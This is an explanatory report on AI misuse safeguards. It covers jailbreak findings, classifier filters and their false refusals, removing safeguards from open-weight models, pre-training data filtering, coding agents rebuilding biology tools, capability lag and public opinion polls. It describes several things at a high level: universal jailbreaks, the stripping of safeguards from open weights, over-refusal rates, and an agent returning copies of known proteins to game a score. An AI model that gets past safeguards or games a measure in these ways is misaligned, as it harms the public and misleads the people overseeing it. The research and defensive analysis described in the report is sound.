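The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers took to find a "universal" jailbreak, which works on a wide range of questions, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. This was a roughly 40-fold increase, but every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Several hours of expert work would put off most casual users, but anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with people who couldn't have found it themselves. In February 2026 AISI announced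 an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time a human expert needs may soon matter less.

Protection varies substantially by developer and type of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's results are therefore weak evidence of how well another company blocks fraud.

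### What filters cost ordinary users

Filters also block harmless requests. An improved version of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly blocked about 1.74 per cent of real traffic on Claude. Because dangerous requests are rare, almost all blocked requests could be harmless even at this rate. If ten in every million requests were dangerous and the filter caught all ten, it would also block about 17,400 harmless ones.

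The filter's mistaken refusals fall mainly on people whose work resembles misuse. If 5 per cent of requests concerned biology and all the mistakes fell on those, the filter would refuse about a third of them, and most other users would never notice. Fable 5 had a similar problem at launch, when it passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. According to an Associated Press story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic has since strengthened the limits on biological research that could also help someone make weapons.

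*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four filter systems, including a newer design intended to reduce these drawbacks. Its first check takes little compute and reads signals inside the model as it works. A second stage takes more compute and considers the question and answer together. The researchers measured robustness by counting serious weaknesses per thousand attack queries, so that a system wouldn't look worse just because it had been tested for longer. They measured refusals on real traffic in the first week after each launch. The newer design was the most robust and needed the least compute, with refusal rates that the researchers called acceptable. Those rates are averages over all traffic, so they don't show whether the refusal rate is acceptable for specialists such as virologists.

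### Monitoring, identity checks and bans

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can miss a harmful plan spread over many innocent-looking requests. Account monitoring searches a customer's history for such plans, using software to flag unusual behaviour and investigators to examine it. Anthropic used both to find the 832 accounts in its study of malicious hacking, then updated its filters with what it learned.

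Monitoring works best on material that somebody has already identified. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company sent 15,079 child safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of the year. About 84 per cent came from matching files to known abuse images, and only 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new ones. Each company can also monitor only its own service. The operator who gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude used other companies' models for the questions Claude would refuse.

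Identity checks let a developer relax its filters for people with a good reason to ask sensitive questions. The checks probably also deter people who fear the police could trace them. They do little against someone with a stolen account, or a scientist with a real job and bad intentions. Developers can't easily measure how often these checks fail, because a person who passes with false details looks like any other approved customer.

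Account bans are the last layer of safeguards. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These figures do not measure misuse, because they include bans for other breaches of Anthropic's terms, such as using Claude from an unsupported country, and can count one person many times.

Some bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one in nine. If the same proportion of all 11.4 million bans were mistaken, about 1.2 million users would have wrongly lost access. The real number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some wrongly banned users will not have appealed.

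### What remains after publication

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses most of these layers.

| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer can keep improving them | They remain until a user removes them |
| Filters | They check every request | They work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring | It covers the developer's customers | None |
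| Identity checks | They can control sensitive uses | They can control only the first downloads |
| Bans | They close an account | None |
| Filtered training data | It limits what the model knows | It still limits what the model knows, unless a user adds the missing material |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting service, which can restore some of the lost safeguards by filtering requests and banning customers. But a person who wants to avoid these controls can choose a more permissive service or run the model privately.

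Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the model is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

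Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can publish an altered version for ordinary users to download. The difficulty of removing safeguards therefore offers little protection against novices, though the cost of running the largest models offers more.

Nobody can count the misuse that follows an open release. Developers receive no record of how people use private copies, and download figures do not show who uses a model or why. Researchers can look for altered models that people share publicly. Casper and colleagues say that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, but that figure doesn't show how many people use those models to cause harm, and some users want an unrestricted model for fiction or security research.

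Technical tracking would help only a little. A developer can hide an identifying mark in a model's weights, but common modifications can erase it. Researchers can also compare two models to see whether one was derived from the other. Doing this for every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods, and it would still miss every private copy. A lack of recorded misuse is therefore weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe.

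### OpenAI's deliberately dangerous model

Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, testing whether it refuses is a poor measure of the worst someone could do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made deliberately dangerous versions of the larger model and kept them private. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

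On long written questions about creating biological threats, the normal version of the model scored zero because it refused to answer. The version with its refusals removed scored above 20 per cent, OpenAI's rough estimate for human experts. It still did worse than the experts on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, one of its strongest hosted models at the time. It had judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's biology tests. Published accounts differ slightly on the results of a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Wallace and colleagues put the altered model one point ahead of o3, while Zhang puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used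 the final version of the model, also shows o3 ahead. The gap is small in either direction, so the two models were about equally good at this test.

OpenAI tested o3 without its refusals to estimate what an attacker could get from it with a jailbreak. This is a reasonable way to measure ability, but comparing gpt-oss with that version of o3 makes the open release look less risky. If o3's safeguards usually worked, an altered gpt-oss would give attackers help that they could not easily get from o3.

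By contrast, OpenAI's comparison with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do, because OpenAI did not alter them in the same way as gpt-oss. Even so, it found that at least one of them came close to gpt-oss on most tests, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

The hacking version barely improved on the original, and neither it nor o3 could complete a simulated attack on a network without help. This result was soon outdated, since OpenAI's hosted models were breaking into a hardened network 16 months later. A developer would have to repeat the exercise for each new open-weight model.

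OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A safeguard is harder to remove if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They filtered much of the dangerous biology out of the training data for all but one model.

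Software filtered the data by searching every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version discarded any document with at least two of these terms, which removed about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a small AI model to review some of the flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The full process used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

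The researchers then tested the models on knowledge related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version that did not show the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no noticeable loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

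O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtering withstood this more than ten times longer than safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so someone with more money could train the models much further.

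Filtering did little when the user supplied the missing material. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then gave the models the abstract containing each answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

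How much this weakness matters depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to help little, because a person who can search for the material can read it without a model. One of the computer-based biology trials gives this view some support, since AI made no clear difference when both groups of novices had the relevant paper. But human experts find and use technical sources better than beginners do, and models trained on biology may have the same advantage over models that weren't. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

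Filtering had less encouraging results at OpenAI. The company filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. This suggests that filtering has to be thorough to work. It does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because half a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective in open-weight models of proteins, but that its effects might not survive further training.

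Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking. A chatbot with little knowledge of dangerous viruses can still be useful to most people, but a model that can't recognise security flaws is bad at programming. *Deep Ignorance* tested factual knowledge rather than practical help, and it used small models. gpt-oss-120b has about 17 times as many weights as those models.

The main weakness of filtering could be an advantage on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous material and connect it to a restricted library for trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers, while a stranger who got past the filters would reach a model that knew much less.

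Specialised biology software is far less likely to have safeguards than chatbots are. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards on 95 per cent of frontier language models but only 1.4 per cent of other biological AI models. Many of these other models are narrow tools for experts, so the difference matters more for trained scientists than for novices.

### Sixteen open problems and a new framework

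Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems for open-weight models. Three concern training data, including whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless documents. Three concern making safeguards resist alteration. Four concern testing, such as which alterations to test and how to examine thousands of models. The last six concern releasing models in stages and tracing them afterwards.

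One idea for a staged release is to split the model so that the user runs part of it and the developer runs the rest. The developer could then watch for misuse and withdraw its part. But splitting the model slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Another idea is to publish the weights in encrypted form, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest open ones.

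Developers report using few of these methods. Casper and colleagues examined documents for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, and only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model. None mentioned training a model to resist alteration, releasing it in stages or tracing copies for safety. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but they have little commercial reason to do it.

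In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed a process for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The developer would estimate the risk from both the original model and altered versions that others might make. If the risk was broadly acceptable, the developer could publish the weights. If it was tolerable only with precautions, the developer would limit access or release the model in stages. If it was unacceptable, the developer would suspend the release.

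Z.AI, which helped write the framework, had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages that August. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and then the company opened wider access through an API. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.AI a chance to find problems while it could still change its plans.

The framework relies on an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users and society's defences, rather than a separate threshold for each. This is reasonable given how little anyone can measure, but a company could use it to reach the answer it wants. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone alters a published model and uses it to cause harm.

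### A difference of kind or of degree

Much of the best-documented misuse involved hosted models, including Grok and Claude. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes misuse of Claude in seven areas of harm. This evidence suggests that hosted and open-weight models may differ only in degree. Tse and colleagues call the contrast "less clean in practice", partly because some companies let customers retrain hosted models in ways that weaken the safeguards.

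Most documented misuse involves hosted models partly because their developers can see what users do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse it reported. But a company can't report misuse that it failed to detect, so these cases don't show what share of misuse it catches.

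Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Next Web. Better safeguards may partly explain this, but the public had access to Fable for only about two of the nine months the report covers, and only vetted organisations had access to Mythos.

With enough effort, an attacker can get a dangerous request past the safeguards on either a hosted or an open-weight model, though the amount of effort differs. Once the safeguards have failed, only a hosted model's developer can fix them for every user. After researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards, Anthropic could add a filter that applied to every user. If someone finds a similar problem in gpt-oss, OpenAI can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep the old one.

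This advantage depends on how well the host uses it. A hosted model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus and has weak filters could be riskier than an open-weight model that never had that ability.

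## How fast capabilities spread and whether defences can be ready

Restricting access to a model usually delays the spread of a dangerous ability but does not prevent it. Even if a company guards its own model well, someone else may soon release one with the same ability and weaker safeguards.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) explains that training the world's best model costs more each year, while matching any given level of ability costs less. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can track the best models by watching a few large data centres. Keeping novices from getting help with making smallpox is harder, because the level of ability required stays fixed while the number of machines that can reach it grows.

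Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large plot of land are enough and inspectors would have to watch every landowner. The scenario is a gradual version of Bostrom's "easy bomb". Real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that these controls were enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI models have no equivalent constraint once their weights are public.

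### How a restricted ability spreads

Training gets cheaper because chips improve and developers learn to get more out of each one. Models of a given ability also get smaller, which lets them run on much cheaper chips. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, compared more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35 per cent on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. That score is a middling level of ability, since the best model scored only 52 per cent.

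Puri then used past cases to estimate the computing power needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images. Ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, could run any of them. The estimate assumes that small models do the work well enough, which Puri accepts nobody has fully proved. Legitimate work such as predicting protein shapes needed more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit on chips strict enough to prevent the campaigns would also prevent that work.

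An open-weight release spreads an ability fastest, because one developer pays for the training and anyone can download the trained model the same day. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* noted that altered open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual abuse images of children.

A rival can also copy a hosted model by distillation, which means training a new model on the hosted model's answers. If the hosted model refuses to explain how to attack a network, the copy will not learn from such explanations. But the copy can still learn to program, and AISI thinks hacking ability largely follows from programming ability.

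### Rebuilding a biology tool from its description

Some developers of specialised biology software publish a paper about a tool but release the tool only to selected users. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) recommends matching the level of access to a tool's risk and verifying that users are legitimate. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around such limits by building or modifying the tools themselves.

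In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents can rebuild a tool from its paper. They gave four agents either the paper's abstract or its full text. Each agent also got the training data, one graphics chip and 12 hours, but no internet access, and had to design, program and train its own version of the tool. The researchers then scored this version on one of the original's main functions, as a percentage of the original's score.

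The simplest of the three tools was a closed-source molecule-design program that the researchers did not name. The next simplest was ProteinMPNN, which proposes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into a given protein shape. The table gives the average of three attempts.

| Agent | Molecule tool, from abstract | Molecule tool, from full paper | ProteinMPNN, from abstract | ProteinMPNN, from full paper |
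|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% | 100.7% | 101.0% | 109.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% | 99.5% | 82.1% | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% | 99.2% | 87.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% | 99.9% | 67.9% | 76.7% |

These results suggest that publishing less about a tool may do little to protect it. The full paper added five to nine percentage points on ProteinMPNN and nothing on the molecule tool. An attempt cost about $13 for the molecule tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN, including the chip. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so someone using a private copy would not have to get past a company's filters.

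An agent could score above 100 per cent without building a better tool, because the agents optimised for one measure that the original developers had less reason to pursue. For the molecule tool, that measure was only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which turned out to be easy to achieve. ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, and the researchers found moderate evidence that the agents may have memorised parts of the public tools. The agents also received the right training data, which an imitator would have to collect. Keeping the data private may therefore protect a tool better than keeping the code private.

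The agents did not clearly reproduce the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. Claude Opus 5 scored at most 60 per cent, and almost none of the structures in that attempt contained a beta sheet, a common element found in 98 of 100 structures from the original. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent by returning copies of known proteins instead of designing new ones. Kimi K3 scored zero every time. Complicated tools therefore seem hard to copy cheaply and quickly for now, although the researchers could not test the stronger Claude Fable 5, which refused the task.

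AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concludes that rebuilding these tools could undermine safeguards that depend on keeping them closed. A person who rebuilt one would still need the expertise to use it and a laboratory to make what it designed.

### Measuring the lag

The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, computes it as

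gap = *D* − *T*

where *D* is the open-weight model's release date and *T* is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. The open-weight GLM-5.2, for example, scored 51 on a general index of ability, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then. The 3.4 months show how long ago the frontier passed GLM-5.2's level. Nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to reach 60.

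In hacking, the latest estimate is that open-weight models lag frontier models by six to seven months, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives for Z.AI's GLM-5.3 in October 2026. AISI's first public estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, was four to seven months, down from six to ten. In general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025, when the estimate was about three months. Raschka's estimate for December 2026 was also about three months. Open-weight models may be catching up in hacking, but these figures do not show that they are catching up in general ability.

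Benchmark scores can understate how far open models lag. Developers can tune their models to public tests, or a model may have seen the questions in training. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Interconnects AI, a newsletter, found open-weight models very far behind on a few unfamiliar tests and less reliable with long inputs. They may therefore take longer than their scores suggest to become capable of attacks that require many hours of unbroken work. A lag counted from the release date also leaves out the time that laboratories have their models before releasing them.

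The same scores can overstate the lag for criminal use. Users can retrain an open-weight model for one purpose or give it better tools, so it can become more capable than its score on release day suggests. A criminal may also get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that refuses.

### Using the delay

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a dangerous ability is foreseen and when it becomes widespread. In that time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments and companies to put more effort into adapting to new abilities, alongside limits on the models.

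Toner was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposed keeping dangerous models from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that such measures may be useful, but thinks trying to make them work indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and still fail. Limited restrictions are worthwhile because they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasts also lengthen it by letting defenders start earlier.

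Whether defenders are ready in time depends heavily on when they can start. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April 2026, and AISI counts that model among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If open-weight models lag by Epoch AI's six to seven months, one can be expected to match it between 7 October and 7 November. Suppose that an organisation with access to the model needs three months, an invented figure, to find the flaws in its software, fix them and install the fixes. The dates on which organisations could start are the real ones on which Anthropic widened access.

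| Work starts | Work ends | Compared with the expected open-weight match |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2026 (first partners) | 7 July 2026 | Three to four months early |
| 2 June 2026 (about 150 more organisations) | 2 September 2026 | One to two months early |
| 6 October 2026 (security teams that apply) | 6 January 2027 | Two to three months late |

If the match takes four months, AISI's lower estimate, it would come on 7 August, and the second group would also be late. It could come later than any of these dates, since an unusually large jump may take unusually long to match. Latecomers can install fixes others have made to widely used programs, but they still have to find and fix the flaws in their own systems.

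### Four defences

Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 included screening rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In spring 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reported the first serious bipartisan US bill to make screening compulsory. A general legal duty to screen was still only a proposal about two and a half years after Biden's order, a period roughly four times the longest current estimate of the hacking lag.

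If suppliers have no duty to screen, an attacker can look for one that does not. Screening also works best on sequences that resemble known threats, so a tool that redesigns a protein while keeping its function could make screening less reliable. Even so, screening would hinder a novice who wanted to copy a known virus, whichever model gave the instructions.

Software patching is much faster, but AI has also shortened the time available for it. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, which shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. The buffer in this case is the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which does not depend on the lag between models.

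Defenders were finding and fixing software flaws at record rates in late 2026, but any published fix can also give attackers a hint about the flaw. Finding flaws faster therefore helps less unless updates also reach users faster. Software projects could release the update at the same time as they publish the fix, and users could turn on automatic updates. Hospitals may be slower to update because they may need to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on.

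Better detection would help against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. If cases double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size. Health agencies can test sewage or samples from travellers, but routine tests mostly look for known diseases. To spot a new one, a laboratory has to sequence much of the genetic material in a sample and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. Toner proposes expanding such monitoring, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Teran's review described continued disruption from changes in US federal funding in spring 2026, which makes a rapid expansion in the US less likely.

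Checks on payments are further along. Since October 2024 Britain has required banks to reimburse many victims of fraudulent bank transfers, which gives banks a reason to stop suspicious ones. Since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. Both measures apply whether or not the scammer used AI. They do less to stop scams involving cryptocurrency, which include many of the investment scams that cost Americans the most. The buffer for fraud has already run out, since Puri's estimates suggest that cheap hardware and small models are enough to commit it.

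### Whether defenders can keep up

Attackers may adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about this between Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities. Delangue says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

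Delangue's argument fits organisations that share the same software or have skilled staff, as Hugging Face does, while Papadatos's fits those with old equipment and small budgets. An early warning does little for a hospital that cannot afford to act on it, so money and staff may matter more than another month of restricted access.

Toner also doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. Several dangerous abilities could arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. If someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, there would be almost no warning. The theft of a frontier model's weights could have the same effect. Toner still prefers preparation to permanent restriction, because better-defended networks and faster vaccine development remain useful after a model has spread.

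Forecasts can be too early or too late. In 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. The Active Site trial that summer found little benefit to novices in the laboratory. Models' hacking abilities, however, improved faster than AISI had projected. An early warning gives defenders extra time if they act on it, but repeated alarms with no attack could make governments less willing to pay for the next defence.

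### How a first major attack might happen

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out what might have caused it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, does this for a biological, chemical or computer attack. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack, and sets out two scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions.

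Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, explained some of the reasoning to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The paper counts a terrorist attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or digital, because companies and governments already test for those risks. He also thinks the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one.

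The prediction about the type of model is hard to prove wrong. It would fail only if the attacker used a well-safeguarded hosted model, and after an attack many people would say the safeguards must have been poor. A fair test would need a definition of "poorly safeguarded" written beforehand, and a rule for how much the AI had to contribute. The Las Vegas attacker consulted ChatGPT but probably gained little from it. A similar bombing that killed 60 people would pass the threshold for harm, even if AI had made little difference.

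Other researchers expect less change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable technology to sophisticated inventions, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. This is a good reason to doubt that terrorists will rush to use the newest frontier model, but it is less reassuring about older capabilities, which become cheap and easy to adapt as they spread.

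CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. If that is right, AI could strengthen terrorist groups for years without any attack that meets the Belfer Center's definition.

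## What polls find about AI risk and how they measure it

More Americans fear people using AI to do harm than fear AI doing harm by itself. The September 2026 results in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compare these fears directly and also cover several questions about AI in general.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which is more concerning? | Humans using AI to harm humanity 52%, autonomous AI agents harming humanity 33%, neither 2%, no opinion 12% |
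| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
| Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | Harm 53%, good 34%, no opinion 13% |
| How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, not at all 45% |
| How important is it that the United States sets up guardrails for AI? | Very 74%, somewhat 17%, not so important 3%, not at all 4% |
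| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself. The gap of 19 percentage points between the two answers is too large to be chance, but the question didn't measure how strongly people leaned each way. Someone who fears both almost equally had to pick one, and the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival must include many who gave each answer.

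The word "humans" also covers a lone terrorist, a fraud ring, a company and a government. Someone who fears a disturbed loner with an open-weight model would give the same answer as someone who fears a president with exclusive access to the best model, though the two might want opposite policies. The result therefore shows that the public worries about misuse, but not whether people are thinking of misuse by individuals.

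*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives the exact wording of the survival question: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Both "could" and "potentially" make it easy to express concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent might reasonably be very concerned, so we can infer little from the 73 per cent figure about how likely people think extinction is. The question also doesn't specify whether the AI acts alone or on somebody's orders.

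### Concern about AI in general

Most polls ask about AI as a whole rather than misuse. Pew Research Center (2026), a non-partisan research organisation, asked 3,488 US adults in June how they felt about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent equally concerned and excited.

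The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). Concern has barely changed since 2023, while models went from writing emails to breaking into hardened networks. This could mean that people don't follow what models can do, or that they don't think of hacking and biological weapons when a question mentions daily life.

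A larger Pew survey in February asked 5,119 adults about the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16 per cent a positive one, and 31 per cent equal amounts of both. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 per cent expecting a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. The clearest majority was on privacy, with 71 per cent expecting AI to make their personal information less secure and 3 per cent expecting it to be more secure.

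Three polling organisations asked whether AI is developing too fast and got similar answers. The AP-NORC figures come from *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). AP-NORC is a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC. YouGov (2026) asked the question twice in slightly different words, and the table shows the earlier version.

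| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | Not reported | 2% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16 per cent of people chose it. In AP-NORC's poll, the answers "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" add up to 99 per cent. The share saying "too fast" was nearly the same in both polls, but "about right" and "too slow" together were 14 points higher in AP-NORC's. One explanation is that people with no firm view say the pace is fine when they have to choose. Opinions may also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

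CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in a poll from the same month that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

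All these figures come from the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. American polls are therefore a poor guide to opinion elsewhere, even though open-weight models published by US companies are available everywhere.

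### Who answers a poll

A poll of a few thousand people can estimate the views of a whole country if the pollster picks participants at random. Pew mails invitations to home addresses picked at random from a Postal Service list that covers 90 to 98 per cent of the population. In each household, it invites the adult with the next birthday, so that whoever opens the post doesn't choose who joins. Recruits join a panel and regularly answer surveys, mostly online, for $5 to $15 per survey. Quinnipiac instead dials random telephone numbers.

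Most people who receive an invitation never take part, though. Gottfried and colleagues show how Pew loses them at each stage. About 12 per cent responded to the recruitment survey, 74 per cent of those agreed to join the panel, 40 per cent of those were still active by February 2026, and 87 per cent of the panel members whom Pew then sampled completed the survey. Multiplying these gives the overall response rate:

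0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.87 ≈ 0.03

Only about 3 per cent of the people Pew tried to reach answered the questions about AI. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. If half the public is worried about AI, but worried people are 10 per cent more likely to take part, then 52.4 per cent of the sample will be worried. Inviting twice as many people would not reduce that error.

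Pollsters reduce such errors by weighting. If young men make up 10 per cent of the population but only 5 per cent of the sample, each young man's answers count double. Pew weights by characteristics including age, sex, education, race, religion, party, voting record and how often people use the internet. Internet use matters especially in a poll about AI, because people who dislike computers may be less willing to join an online panel, though Pew interviewed 189 of its February respondents by telephone. Weighting cannot correct for differences that pollsters haven't measured. If people who distrust technology companies also avoid surveys, and resemble other people in every respect that Pew records, the poll will miss some of that distrust.

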